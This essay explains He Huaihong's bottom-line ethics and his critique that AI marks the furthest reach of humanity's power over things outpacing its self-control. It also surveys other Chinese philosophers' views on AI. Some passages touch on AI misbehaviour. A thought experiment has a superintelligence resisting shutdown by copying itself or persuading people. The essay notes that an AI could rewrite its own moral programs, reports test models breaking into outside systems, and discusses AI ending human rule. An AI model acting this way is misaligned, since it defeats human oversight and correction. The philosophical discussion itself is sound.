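# He Huaihong's critique of modern material civilization and the place of AI in it

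## Who He Huaihong is and the ethics behind the critique

He Huaihong (何怀宏, born 1954) is a Chinese moral philosopher at Peking University. He argues that modern people have put most of their effort into gaining power over nature and the goods this power brings, while their ability to govern their desires and their use of power has fallen behind. He sees artificial intelligence as the furthest point this imbalance has reached. As a remedy, he proposes self-restraint through a small set of moral rules that everyone accepts and a shift in values away from possession and bodily comfort toward the life of the mind and spirit.

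He Huaihong made this argument late in a career spent mostly on other subjects. The Berggruen Institute's profile *Huaihong He* lists ten major translations from the 1980s, among them John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which he translated jointly, and Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The two American philosophers disagree about taxation and inequality, but both put moral constraints ahead of goals. Rawls held that the right has priority over the good, so a society may not sacrifice the basic liberties of some members to increase total welfare. Nozick treated individual rights as "side constraints", limits on what anyone, including the state, may do in pursuit of any aim. He Huaihong's own ethics has a similar structure.

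From the 1990s he wrote on moral principles, above all in *A Theory of Conscience* (良心论), and on Chinese history. Two historical books, *Hereditary Society* (世袭社会) and *Selection Society* (选举社会), look at Chinese social history through traditional ideas of justice. A "selection society" chooses its officials by merit, as China did for more than two thousand years, first by recommendation and then by examination. He does not mean elections, although the Chinese word is the same. He Huaihong holds that this system gave almost everyone, however humble, an equal chance of high office. That is an overstatement, since women could not sit the examinations. The research let him compare modern civilization with a long-lived one, whose traditions he calls "the least bad" in history, adapting Churchill's remark about democracy.

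More recently, He Huaihong has turned to ethics in a high-technology age, civilization and desire, and war and peace. He pursued these interests as a 2019–2020 fellow of the Berggruen Institute's China Center, which has brought Chinese AI scientists and philosophers together for discussions since late 2017.

### Bottom-line ethics

At Brookings' *The Chinese Discourse on Moral Decay in the PRC* (2015), a Washington event that launched his first book in English, He Huaihong said that many people in China no longer dare to help an elderly person who has fallen in the street, because some of those who fall fake an injury and then demand money from whoever picked them up. A passing stranger owes the person some help, such as a hand up or a call for an ambulance, but not a fortune or a life.

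In a newspaper article, *Looking at the Problem of Ethical Baseline from Fan MeiZhong's Trouble*, He Huaihong (2008) defined the bottom line in his bottom-line ethics (底线伦理) as the duties that people must perform and deserve blame for neglecting. They include the old prohibitions on killing, robbing and deceiving, some help for people in danger, and the basic requirements of one's profession. Giving up one's own life to save another's goes beyond these duties. It is noble and worth encouraging, but others can forgive a person who does not do it, and no one should impose it as a universal duty.

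The article dealt with a harder case than a fall in the street. During the Sichuan earthquake of May 2008, a schoolteacher, Fan Meizhong, fled the classroom ahead of the pupils and later defended this in writing. Almost everyone who commented online condemned Fan. He Huaihong based his judgment on Fan's job. An ordinary office worker who ran first would probably have escaped blame, but a teacher is responsible for pupils, often minors, and Fan had done next to nothing for them. Fan had also turned an excuse into a rule, in effect telling people that he would do the same next time.

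He Huaihong thought that Guo Songmin, who debated Fan on television, had also breached a basic duty, that of letting an opponent speak. Guo interrupted, shouted insults and at one point walked out. The article did not condemn Fan as a person. He Huaihong argued that acts can be judged by fairly clear standards, whereas character is hard to judge from a distance and people can change.

Instinct only partly excuses Fan. An earthquake leaves less time to think than a slowly sinking ship, but what people do without thinking depends on views and habits they have already formed, so everyone needs daily practice in acting rightly. On this view, restraint is an ability that people have to build up before they need it. He Huaihong later applies much the same thought to humankind in his critique of technology.

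He Huaihong sets the standard so low partly for the sake of equality. He told the Brookings audience that people in traditional China expected those in power to behave like sages but did not expect the same of everyone else. A society of equals needs a standard that everyone can meet, and anyone who wants to live by a higher one is free to do so. He traces the underlying distinction, between norms that bind everyone and values that individuals pursue, to Kant.

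He Huaihong also argues from agreement. In a 2012 essay that opens his English collection, Brookings' *New Principles* (2016), he answers relativists, who deny that any moral principle is universal, by pointing to intuitions he finds in every civilization, religion and legal code: nothing can justify killing the innocent, and people need some basic social order to be safe. He concedes that these principles are "very limited, very primitive" but counts that as their merit, because a foundation should hold up many different buildings.

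Societies do converge at this level of generality, but they agree on less than it seems. Societies that all forbade killing the innocent have disagreed violently about who was innocent. A prohibition on killing also settles little about an act that only might kill, as is usual with a new technology.

Chinese history gives him a further motive. In the same essay, he writes that the country's old official ideology began as a theory of revolution and never provided the tools to govern a lasting state, so lofty rhetoric drifted away from how people live. He calls moral demands beyond most people's reach "high-toned morality" (高调道德). He Huaihong was a boy when the Cultural Revolution began in 1966, and he recalls the anger and fighting of those years. That experience probably left him wary of movements that set out to make people perfect.

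### From basic duties to limits on power

For society as a whole, He Huaihong gives priority to securing basic obligations and preventing the worst, up to the collapse of the society itself. Anyone who accepts that priority has reason to look first at power and whatever holds it in check, because the scale of the worst killing, robbery and fraud depends on how much the wrongdoer is able to do. A government that starves a province does far more harm than a thief who ruins a household. Someone who wants to bring about an ideal society, by contrast, needs power to do it, and usually the more the better.

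His earlier work deals with political power. In *New Principles*, He Huaihong proposes replacing the three Confucian guidelines, under which the ruler directs the subject, the father the son and the husband the wife. Under his new guidelines, the people guide the government, rightness guides human beings, and the living guide all things. The first reverses the old relation of ruler and subject. He argues that government differs from other institutions in holding the power to compel, so those who hold that power must answer to those who do not. The third ranks life above things, a ranking he uses again in his critique of technology.

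The rest of the English collection shares this concern. The contents page from Brookings (2016) lists chapters on containing the corruption of power, the death penalty, civil disobedience, and applying the "principle of life" to international politics. In his 2015 talk, He Huaihong suggested that China's anti-corruption campaign might count as putting minimum standards into practice. But he added that its leaders were speaking from the standpoint of a single party, in a country where party and state are one.

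He Huaihong's shift in focus from political power to technology began with a complaint about China. In 2012 he wrote that the country's economy and the strength of its state had surged, but "its culture and ethics seem to have lagged behind". Later he made a similar argument about humankind as a whole, whose culture and ethics he saw lagging behind its technology.

By the 2015 talk he was already broadening his critique. He said that always trying to be the fastest is dangerous, that the materialism and consumerism that come with it concern the whole world, and that a society should aim at what lasts. People have needed only some 10,000 to 12,000 years to get from hunting and gathering to the present, while the dinosaurs, the mightiest animals of their time, lived on earth for more than 100 million. He asked whether human beings, now the most powerful creatures, will last as long. The comparison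 is weaker than it sounds, because dinosaurs were a vast group of species and an asteroid impact, not their own strength, ended most of them. But it does show that being the strongest doesn't guarantee survival, which is enough for his argument here.

Applying the argument to technology creates two difficulties that the political version did not have. The first is that a constitution can bind the identifiable holders of political power, but technical power is spread across laboratories, companies, armies and customers, and it is much less clear who would restrain it. The second comes from bottom-line ethics itself. He Huaihong wants people to change their values as well as keep basic rules, but he treats values as a matter of free personal choice, so by his own principles he can recommend that change but not demand it.

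### The terms and the texts

The critique relies on two paired terms. *Control over things* (控物能力) is the human capacity to command nature and material objects through science and technology. *Self-control* (自控能力) is the capacity of people and societies to govern their own desires and their use of power. It includes personal restraint, such as refusing another drink, but also the laws, treaties and customs by which whole societies hold themselves back. For example, people needed control over things to split the atom, and they need self-control to keep nuclear weapons out of a war.

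A *material civilization* is one whose leading values are material goods, comfort and the power to produce them. Making things or being rich does not by itself make a civilization material in this sense.

In writing about AI, He Huaihong draws on the idea of the *Axial Age*, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers's name for the centuries around 500 BCE. Lasting philosophical and religious traditions arose in several regions during this period, when Confucius taught in China, the Buddha in India, prophets in Israel and the early philosophers in Greece.

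His texts on technology, and on the questions about nature and growth that led up to it, include the following.

- **2015:** "Ecological Ethics: Spiritual Resources and Philosophical Foundations", a chapter on the ethics of nature in *Social Ethics in a Changing China* (2015).
- **November 2015:** the Washington talk, which urges societies to aim at lasting rather than at speed.
- **March 2020:** "Think about Artificial Intelligence as if We're Back in the Axial Age" (回到轴心时代思考人工智能), an essay in a Chinese volume whose 17 contributors the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom* lists.
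- **January 2021:** *Within the Limits of Human Nature* (2021) (在人性的范围内), a ten-page article in the journal of East China Normal University on the imbalance between control over things and self-control.

He Huaihong's ethics is much better covered in English than his writing on technology. *Social Ethics in a Changing China* collects 19 essays, none with AI in the title. The philosopher Stephen Angle called the translation excellent in his review for *The China Quarterly*. The 2015 talk survives in an English transcript made through an interpreter. The 2020 volume has an English edition, edited by Song (2021), which is free to download according to *New Book*, a notice on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way. That edition is a selection of nine philosophers, so the Chinese original is the place to look for He Huaihong's essay.

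The 2021 article is in Chinese with an English abstract. In the Chinese abstract, He Huaihong blames the modern "myth" of endless progress in a single direction for two excesses: technology that goes beyond what people can control, and high-toned morality that goes beyond what they can bear. The English abstract replaces "high-toned morality" with a vague phrase about the "moral domain", which obscures the link between his ethics of minimum duties and his critique of technology. In both, he objects to people who take human capacities to be without limit.

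## How modern civilization came to pursue power over things

He Huaihong's 2021 article starts from the imbalance between control over things and self-control. His diagnosis can be set out as an argument in four steps.

1. Control over things accumulates from one generation to the next.
2. Self-control does not accumulate in the same way.
3. The wider the gap between the two, the greater the danger.
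4. So the greatest dangers now come from humanity itself.

In the abstract, He Huaihong asserts the gap and the danger, but he writes only that major dangers "may" come from humanity, which is more cautious than the list. The two claims about accumulation are a reconstruction. The argument needs them, or similar claims, to rule out the possibility that the gap is an accident of the last century that the next one will correct.

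Technical knowledge accumulates because people can write it down and build it into objects. A teenager can learn in a year the calculus that the best mathematicians of the seventeenth century struggled to invent, and a driver can use an engine without knowing any metallurgy. A labourer can sustain roughly 75 watts of useful work through a day, while an ordinary car engine can deliver 75 kilowatts, as much as a thousand labourers. This comparison is an illustration, not He Huaihong's evidence, and energy is a rough measure of control over things. A laboratory that makes a virus more contagious may use less electricity than a restaurant, because its power comes from what its staff know how to do.

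Machines can be passed down from parent to child, but each child has to develop self-control anew, at least the personal kind. According to Resilience's *The Evolution of Modernity*, people today are biologically the same as people 10,000 years ago, while the machines and energy sources that shape their habits are very recent.

*An illusion with a future* draws the same contrast and treats belief in progress as a faith. The growth of scientific knowledge does not imply that people will become fairer or calmer, but believers in progress assume that ethics and politics can advance as science does, cumulatively and with no obvious limit.

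Western scientists have had this worry too. *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, published in The New Atlantis, cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's prediction that science would bring great misery unless ethics progressed with it. Progress in ethics could mean inventing new principles to suit new tools, or it could mean that people come closer to living by principles they already profess, as Abraham Lincoln hoped they would with the Declaration of Independence. He Huaihong's view is closer to Lincoln's. His bottom-line ethics rests on prohibitions that he thinks every civilization already knows, so for him the difficulty is mostly in keeping them.

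### Human nature and the myth of progress

He Huaihong thinks the imbalance should send people back to the question of human nature, which they now seldom ask. He describes human nature as containing an ideal possibility and also marking a limit on what is feasible. Together, these set the rough range of what people can hope for and do. He writes that human nature can be good and that humankind tends toward the good, but he doubts that humankind can become perfect "universally and without limit" (普遍和无限地).

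Those are two separate doubts. A few people may become saints even if not everyone can, and everyone may improve in some respect, for example by giving up slavery, without improving forever.

Self-control may catch up with technology if it is only lagging behind, but if it has a ceiling, technology will keep moving further ahead of it. He Huaihong's talk of limits suggests a ceiling. Even so, people who will never be perfect may be capable of much more restraint than they show now, and an argument about human nature in general can't establish how much more.

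The sociologist Zhao Dingxin (2026) goes further in *智人性与加速问题*, arguing that *Homo sapiens* has five traits that people can no more change than a tiger can live on vegetables. One is that humans are small-group animals. Since settling down, they have needed large, complex societies, and this mismatch has produced ever larger organizations. Zhao argues that an age of acceleration magnifies such tensions and raises the risk to society as a whole. In this account, which puts less weight on greed than He Huaihong's does, even moderate people could end up working in organizations that none of them can steer.

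He Huaihong calls the opposing view the myth of endless progress. His Chinese word for "myth" (迷思) imitates the sound of the English word, using characters that mean roughly "bewildered thought". He doesn't deny that things can improve. As an alternative, he suggests cyclical improvement with constant rebalancing, though he says only that such a path is not out of the question.

The first excess he blames on the myth is technology beyond human control. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are an example. Manufacturers sold them for about forty years before chemists realized in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Nobody had intended the damage or known how to look for it. Oxford University Press' *How dangerous is technology?* (2017) gives a general reason to expect such cases: people innovate at the edge of what they understand, and as knowledge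 grows, each person understands a smaller share of it.

China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, is a clear example of the other excess, high-toned morality. Officials merged farms into communes, replaced family kitchens with communal canteens and expected farmers to work for the collective good with little private reward. As part of a campaign to overtake Britain, they also sent farmers from the fields to smelt steel in backyard furnaces. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

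Uncontrolled advances in chemistry and the demand for impossible virtue, both blamed on the same belief, can reinforce each other. A government that thinks people can become perfect has little reason to guard against what imperfect people will do with great power. If it has such power itself, it is tempted to use it on people who fail to become perfect.

Still, a chemist who develops a better refrigerant does not have to believe in endless progress, and neither does the company that sells it. Each may want only the next improvement. To explain why the improvements never stop, He Huaihong needs either a belief so widespread that people no longer notice it or a mechanism that works without belief.

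### Why growth lost its limits

The historian Jin Guantao (2007) sought to explain how unlimited growth came to seem legitimate. In *現代性及其面臨的挑戰*, a lecture on modernity and its challenges, he discussed *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome, which warned that a finite planet could not support endless economic growth. Jin thought people had ignored the warning because it clashed with the values of modern society.

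Markets and technology are ancient, but Jin argues that in traditional societies they developed only to a certain point, sometimes because of how those societies were organized and sometimes because of disease or disasters, natural or man-made. Three modern values removed the limits on their development.

One was *instrumental reason*, the use of reason to find the most efficient means to a goal. In traditional societies, reason had to stay within the bounds of what Jin calls "ultimate concern", meaning faith and the deepest questions about how to live. Jin reads the death of Socrates as a sign of how much the Greeks feared reason that crossed those bounds. After the Reformation, Protestants kept their faith in God but used reason to examine nature, society and the human body and treated them as objects to be used. Faith and reason no longer interfered with each other, so people could apply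 reason to everything.

Another was individual rights. Once people accept that adults may do what they choose within the law, whether or not it is good, they have a moral basis for the market. Jin insists that free people's right to exchange what they own, rather than wealth, makes the market legitimate. This justification does not define how much exchange is enough.

The nation-state supplied the framework, because individuals who build a society by contract must know who belongs to it, and national identity defined who did. States could then unify their home markets and make agreements with one another. In Jin's account, the three values were largely in place in the West by the French Revolution, just as the Industrial Revolution took off. Before 1848, the fastest voyage round the world took at least eleven months. By 1872, a traveller could do it in eighty days, and in 1875 the world's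 railways carried nearly 1.4 billion passengers.

The last development was the consumer society, which emerged in the 1950s. Market economies had suffered repeated crises because poor people could not buy all that factories produced. Part of the solution was to keep the economy growing, so that even the smallest share would be enough to live on, and to use advertising to stimulate desires far beyond need. Jin worries that this works only while the economy grows, and that a social crisis will follow as soon as growth stops.

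This history makes a change of heart look less effective than He Huaihong hopes. A worker who has stopped believing in progress still needs a job, and the job depends on growth. The two thinkers have similar views, since Jin also thinks the system rests on values, but in Jin's account those values are now built into property law, wages and state budgets.

The Soviet Union fits He Huaihong's explanation better than Jin's. It suppressed private markets and individual rights, yet it pursued steel, dams and rockets as eagerly as any capitalist country. It and its rivals shared a belief in material progress and a fear of falling behind one another. Neither thinker gives that fear enough weight. Jin blames unrestrained competition between nation-states for the First World War, but such competition can also drive the pursuit of control over things. A government that wants stronger weapons than its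 neighbour's has a reason to seek that control even if its people care little for comfort.

The history also does not show that earlier people had more self-control. According to Oxford University Press, people worked bronze and iron because they wanted better weapons as well as ploughs. If plague or famine halted a kingdom's growth, its people did not choose restraint. Some traditional institutions did direct ambition elsewhere, such as China's examinations, which rewarded mastery of the classics. But much of what admirers of the past credit to wisdom was probably due to weakness.

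Modern people also learned demanding self-discipline. Jin describes how Maurice of Nassau, the Dutch commander who reformed his army around 1600, split the loading and firing of a matchlock gun into 42 separate movements, each with its own name and command, and had soldiers drill them. Those soldiers controlled their bodies and their fear better than most warriors before them, but they did so to kill more efficiently. He Huaihong's idea of self-control also includes governing how people use power, which an army can fail to do even with perfect discipline.

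### Whether self-control has grown

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker assembles the best-known evidence that self-control accumulates. He argues that violence has declined over the course of history. Homicide rates in European countries fell between tenfold and fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. Drawing on the sociologist Norbert Elias, Pinker argues that people learned to check their impulses as rulers took control of the use of force and trade gave people a reason not to kill strangers, and that they passed the habit on through manners and upbringing.

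The book has had admirers in the Chinese-speaking world. Lin's essay *谁为现代立法？* is critical of Pinker but cites the Taiwanese scholar Qian Yongxiang, who had seen no comprehensive and persuasive case for progress in history before this book.

If Pinker is even roughly right, the unqualified claim that self-control does not accumulate is false, because it builds up in courts, police forces, schools and customs. A child born in Sweden today does not have to work out alone that duelling is absurd. He Huaihong can't dismiss this as mere external restraint, because he applies the term self-control to societies as well as individuals.

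One can still defend the weaker claim that self-control accumulates but is easier to lose than technical knowledge. Germany in the 1930s abandoned the rule of law within a few years but kept its chemists and engineers. Restraint also spreads less easily than power. Once one country had built an atomic bomb, every country had to live with the result, but restraint protects everyone only if all the countries that have such bombs keep showing it.

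The fall in everyday violence may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *弱势世界假设*, the Chinese translation of his "vulnerable world hypothesis", the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2018) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from ordinary materials. Nuclear weapons happen to be hard to make, but people could not have known that before they did the physics.

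Such an event could outweigh Pinker's trend even if it were very unlikely in any given year. Murderers kill a little under half a million people a year worldwide. If each year also carried a 1 in 18,000 chance of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people, the catastrophe would, on average, kill about as many people per year as murderers do. Yet the chance of going eighty years without it would be more than 99%. A long peace is therefore very weak evidence of whether the danger is negligible or larger than all ordinary violence put together.

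This reply is compatible with Pinker's figures. It shows that danger could have grown while violence fell, but not that it did. Liu (2020), in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机*, argues that danger has grown because frontier technology has become more powerful and harder to control, while the several lines of defence that should protect people from it all have serious holes. Nuclear weapons are the simplest example, since before 1945 no government could have destroyed most of the world's large cities in an afternoon.

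The comparison with natural dangers also supports He Huaihong's view. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural dangers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out the species each century, humans would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting this long. The natural risk of extinction is therefore probably lower than that, although the inference is not conclusive, since only a species that survived could make it. Humans have had the means to destroy themselves for less than a century, which is far too short a record to support a similar conclusion about human-made risks.

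But widening the gap doesn't always increase the danger. A tsunami warning system gives people more control over things without improving their self-control, yet it saves lives. The third step of the argument holds only for technical power that can do great harm when someone misuses or misunderstands it.

### The moral credit due to material progress

He Huaihong describes the modern pursuit of goods as the satisfaction of desires for things and for bodily comfort (物欲、体欲). That description is unfair to much of what people have done with their power. They have used it to keep children alive, for example, and parents' wish for their children to live is not a desire for things or comfort. For most of history, close to half of all children died before growing up, but today about 4 in 100 die before their fifth birthday.

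He has reason to say so, since his own ethics includes a basic duty to help people in danger. Someone who develops a vaccine or a hardier strain of wheat makes it possible to meet that duty for millions of strangers, which good will alone could not do.

He Huaihong can answer that his criticism is narrower. In the Chinese abstract he objects to pursuing control over things and bodily satisfaction "single-mindedly" (一意), and the English version loses the force of that word. A society can value medicine highly without making comfort its main aim. This answer is fair, but in giving it he would concede that his critique concerns priorities and the uses of surplus, and that much of material civilization was never at fault.

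The end of smallpox shows how hard it is to divide the credit between technique and cooperation. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, but the last natural case was in 1977. For most of the time between, people had the technique but lacked the organization and cooperation to use it everywhere. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign in 1958 and donated vaccine to it, but also produced the smallpox virus as a weapon.

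Pinker, too, credits institutions with much of the escape from poverty. Lin recounts that *Enlightenment Now* lists five causes. The first is the decline of communism, as Pinker argues that totalitarian planning brought shortage, stagnation and often famine. The Chinese edition omits this cause, which bears most directly of the five on He Huaihong's older subject, restraint on political power.

The criticism that people are too attached to material goods does not apply to the more than 600 million who still go hungry. They first need more control over soil, water and disease.

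## Why He Huaihong sees AI as the culmination

A better pump or a hardier strain of wheat gives people more control over one part of nature. AI adds to something more general, the intelligence people used to design the pump and breed the wheat. This is the main reason to treat AI as more than just another new machine.

In the abstract of his 2021 article, He Huaihong sees "high and new technology" (高新技术) slipping out of human control. This stock Chinese phrase covers AI along with fields such as gene editing, but the abstract does not single out AI. The steps from his diagnosis to AI are therefore partly a reconstruction.

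People came to command other animals because they can plan, talk and pass on what they learn, even though a horse is faster than its rider and an elephant could crush its keeper.

Most older tools added to strength or reach. A crane lifts what no arm could, while its operator decides where the load goes. Other old tools, such as writing and the abacus, helped with memory and arithmetic, but people still had to decide what to write down or add up, and what to do with the answer.

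AI takes over part of that work. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of AI"), Han Shuifa (2019), a philosopher in He Huaihong's department, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero. The program started with only the basic rules of Go, taught itself the game and beat earlier versions of AlphaGo, which had defeated the best human players. Han counts the AI of the time as weak AI, which pursues goals that people set and stops when they want it to. Strong AI would learn, act and choose goals by itself. People who use weak AI let it search for the means to their goals, and with strong AI they would let it choose the goals too.

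If people command horses because they are more intelligent, a superintelligence would have the same advantage over people. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang drew roughly this conclusion in 2018, according to *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a survey of Chinese AI ethics by Hou Naizhen (侯乃禎, 2022). Zhao thought the fatal danger would come from an AI that could invent language and reflect on its own system as a whole. In his view, such an AI would be like a god, and humans would lose their standing in the world.

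The argument is weakest in assuming that intelligence alone brings command. Humans also had hands, large numbers and the help of earlier generations, and a superintelligence would need chips, electricity and some way to act. Han notes that an AI would have trouble becoming truly independent while people controlled and supplied what it needed to exist. So the argument shows only that a superintelligence *could* end human rule. But people may well provide what it lacks, because doing so is useful. A company might let a program run its warehouse, then its purchasing, then its hiring, without anyone deciding to give up control.

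The possibility matters especially to He Huaihong, whose new guidelines place the living above things. Self-control also works only on power that people still have, so if AI took control over things out of human hands, more self-control would come too late to help.

### What the Axial Age has to do with AI

In the title of his 2020 essay, He Huaihong asks readers to think about AI as if they were back in the Axial Age. According to the table of contents published by the Berggruen Institute, the same volume includes an essay by Zhao Tingyang, who says the infinite advancement of technology may be a "dangerous gamble". Both philosophers, then, connect AI with the belief in endless progress.

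In *The Origin and Goal of History* (1949), Karl Jaspers wrote that humankind had lived ever since on what people thought and created in the Axial Age, and had returned to it with each new surge of the spirit. He thought the modern age of science was more like the remote time when people first made tools and used fire than a second Axial Age. Those early advances had changed the conditions of life but had not yet given people guidance on how to live.

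On that scheme, AI is a new kind of fire. The most likely purpose of He Huaihong's return is to examine it through the questions of Confucius or the Buddha, who asked what a person should want and become. This would fit the end of the 2021 abstract, where he recommends turning from control over things to the growth of the spirit. It would also fit a wider tendency in Chinese philosophy. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Bing Song cites the philosopher Thomé Fang's observation that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism all stress self-restraint and constant introspection. She writes that many Chinese philosophers conclude that people will not create morally sound AI unless they are ethically reflective themselves.

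The history of the Axial Age is less encouraging than its ideas. China's great teachers of restraint lived among warring kingdoms, and Qin, the kingdom that finally conquered the rest, had organized itself for farming and war and had little regard for Confucians. The teachings outlived Qin by two thousand years, and He Huaihong admires that kind of endurance. But they did not stop Qin, and anyone who hopes that ancient wisdom will govern a race to build AI has to explain why it would be more effective now.

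### Three claims in one word

Calling AI the culmination of modern civilization can mean that AI continues the same pursuit of power over things (continuation), that it is the highest stage of that pursuit (summit), or that it may turn that power against the people who hold it (reversal). These claims need not all be true together. For example, an AI that always obeyed could be the summit without any reversal, while a virus that escaped from a laboratory could devastate the society that made it without being the summit.

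He Huaihong's writing best supports the view that AI is a continuation of modern technology. He blames a single belief for modern technology in general, which plainly includes AI. The editors of Noema, the magazine that ran Song's essay, raised a similar worry when they asked whether algorithms "spun from the same philosophical thread" would lock people even more firmly into the path of industrial modernity.

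AI also grew out of the study of the mind, which He Huaihong's account makes easy to forget. Han describes AI as what thousands of years of research on consciousness and the mind have been leading to. Philosophers who asked what reasoning is were not trying to control nature, and without their logic there would be no computers. Han also thinks AI can help people understand their own minds by giving them another kind of intellect to compare with their own. But Han says this research aimed to strengthen the human intellect as well as understand it, so a wish for power was present there too. Much of AI's history, especially its funding, does continue modern material civilization, but not all of it does.

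The claim that AI is the culmination of modern material civilization is weaker. He Huaihong's abstract does not rank technologies, and a belief in endless progress rules out a last stage. His diagnosis supports, at most, the claim that AI is the furthest stage so far.

Energy use does not make AI the culmination either. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world total, and projected about 945 for 2030. AI accounts for only part of this. Meanwhile, the cost of getting a given level of performance from AI has fallen steeply, so measuring a civilization's power by its electricity use would miss much of the growth in AI.

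He Huaihong's diagnosis only partly supports the idea of a reversal, in which AI takes command for purposes of its own. He says that technology is going beyond human control, but a technology can escape control without acquiring any purpose, as the gases that damaged the ozone layer did. He also writes that the major dangers may come from humankind itself, which fits an AI that does harm because its makers were careless or its owners ruthless. An AI that takes command for its own purposes would be a different sort of danger, and the diagnosis alone gives no reason to expect it.

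### Whether AI is still a tool

In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the Continuity Theory of AI"), Yang Qingfeng (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, rejects the common view that AI develops along a single line, from the programmable computer through machine learning to today's models and then superintelligence. On that view, AI remains a tool and merely becomes a better one.

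Yang finds three breaks in it. The first is technical and comes when AI turns from a tool into an agent. The second is philosophical and comes when advanced agents become knowers in their own right, with experience that no human body could have. The third is a break in existence. Zhao Tingyang had spoken of an "upgrade of existence", meaning that an invention can open a new possible world and so change how people live. Yang thinks "upgrade" still suggests gradual improvement and prefers "leap", after Kierkegaard's leap of faith.

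One of Yang's examples is RT-2, a robot-control model from Google DeepMind that could work out which object in front of it might serve as a makeshift hammer. Another is a thought experiment about switching a machine off. Nobody owes a broken hammer an explanation before throwing it away, but if people tried to shut down a superintelligence, it might freeze in fear, copy itself elsewhere, or talk them out of it.

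If Yang is right, the history of ploughs and engines is a poor guide to AI, and "control over things" is the wrong name for what people do with it. But people can build a new kind of thing for the same reasons they built earlier tools. A company may want only a better tool and end up with something else. The reversal claim even depends on AI being different in kind, since an ordinary tool cannot take command from its user. RT-2 shows less than Yang suggests, because the robot chose how to carry out a person's instruction and did not choose its own task.

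He Huaihong and Yang disagree more sharply about what to do in practice. In an interview with Xinmin Weekly (2025), Yang argued that people should see humanoid robots as "potential others" and build firm values into their basic design, but should not restrict their ability to evolve. He Huaihong could hardly accept this, because the robots' power would keep growing while the values meant to govern it stayed fixed, the same imbalance he sees in civilization. Han, who is not a pessimist, points out that an AI able to copy itself could presumably also rewrite its programs, including the moral ones.

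Li Jianhua's position is nearly the opposite of Yang's. In *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence* (2024), Li argues that even a super AI would not subvert the human ethical world, because ethical relations, laws and orders belong only to humans. Robots can take part in ethical life through their programs, but they are not true ethical subjects because they lack self-awareness and cannot explain their actions. Humans bear all the responsibility for AI.

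Li's claim that ethics is exclusive to humans is about moral standing, whereas He Huaihong's fear is about power. A flood has no moral standing but can still destroy a city. Similarly, even if Li is right, a superintelligence might leave humans unable to act on their ethics. "Preset programs" is also a poor description of systems that learn most of their behaviour from data, often in ways their makers did not foresee.

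Li's view of responsibility nevertheless strengthens He Huaihong's critique. If people are fully responsible for what AI does, but nobody can fairly be held responsible for what is beyond anyone's control, then they must be responsible for the earlier decision to build and release the system. People can still judge that decision by ordinary duties, without first settling whether machines are subjects.

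### Whether people can keep pace

Han questions a more basic assumption, that human nature is fixed, on which He Huaihong's limits seem to rest. Han accuses pessimists of inconsistency because they expect humans to lose by assuming that AI will improve without end while humans stay as they are. Han argues that evolution did not stop with the present generation, and that people extend their own abilities when they develop better AI.

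Han supports this with a thought experiment in which the earliest modern humans argue as today's critics do. They object that cooked food would alter their bodies and make some of them cleverer than others, that houses would destroy their way of life, and that clothes would offend their idea of human beauty. If they had succeeded in refusing all three, nobody would be alive today to admire ancient civilization or worry about losing the modern one.

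It is a good argument against treating whatever humans are today as sacred. As an argument about risk, though, it leaves out that early humans made their changes slowly and in small groups. A band that built bad huts endangered itself, and its neighbours could learn from the mistake, but a superintelligence that went wrong might leave no one alive to learn from it.

Han considers gene editing too slow in any case. Parents who had an embryo's genes edited today would wait until the mid-2040s for the child to finish school. Han puts more hope in links between brains and computers, which could give adults new memory and skills. Han acknowledges that someone might control a person's brain through a hidden back door in the device. Han also acknowledges that if people could swap sets of memories, one body might hold several identities, or several bodies might share one, and the usual basis for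 speaking of free will would be gone. People who used such devices to keep up with AI might no longer be the people whom He Huaihong wanted to keep in charge.

Han also argues that if humans stopped improving, AI would stay at its present level forever, since all its progress comes from them. That was reasonable in 2019, but AI systems have since begun to do part of the research themselves, for example by writing code that developers use to build the next models, so progress no longer comes from people alone. In 2026, models from several leading developers also broke into outside computer systems during tests. Together, these developments make it hard to assume that human control will keep up by itself, although AI's role in research does not prove that control is failing, and the break-ins fell far short of machines taking power from people.

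The best reply to Han, which requires no forecast, is that he promises more intelligence when He Huaihong is asking for more restraint. Intelligent people start wars and ruin themselves by gambling. An implant that doubled everyone's memory would give people more control over things but might not improve their self-control.

### Whether humans have to be in charge

Some philosophers doubt that the end of human rule would be a great loss. Song cites this as a reason there has been less panic about AI in China than in the West. None of the three main Chinese traditions gives humans the supreme place in the universe. Classical thinkers saw humans as part of a trinity with heaven and earth, able to flourish only by following nature's laws. Buddhists hold that all sentient beings are equal. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so a digital being could be just another creature with greater powers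 than ours.

Song adds that the *I Ching*, the ancient Book of Changes, taught Chinese readers to expect constant change and not to treat uncertainty as a fault to correct. A less philosophical reason for calm, she says, is that many Chinese philosophers don't believe machines will become more intelligent than people. Their calm would then depend on a prediction, and if it is wrong, they would be no better protected than anyone else.

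In 2020 the philosopher Peng Guoxiang based an argument on the point about human-centredness. According to Hou, Peng holds that people see conscious AI as a threat only because they already assume AI must be a tool under human control. If they regarded it as a creature somewhat like themselves, it might become a friend.

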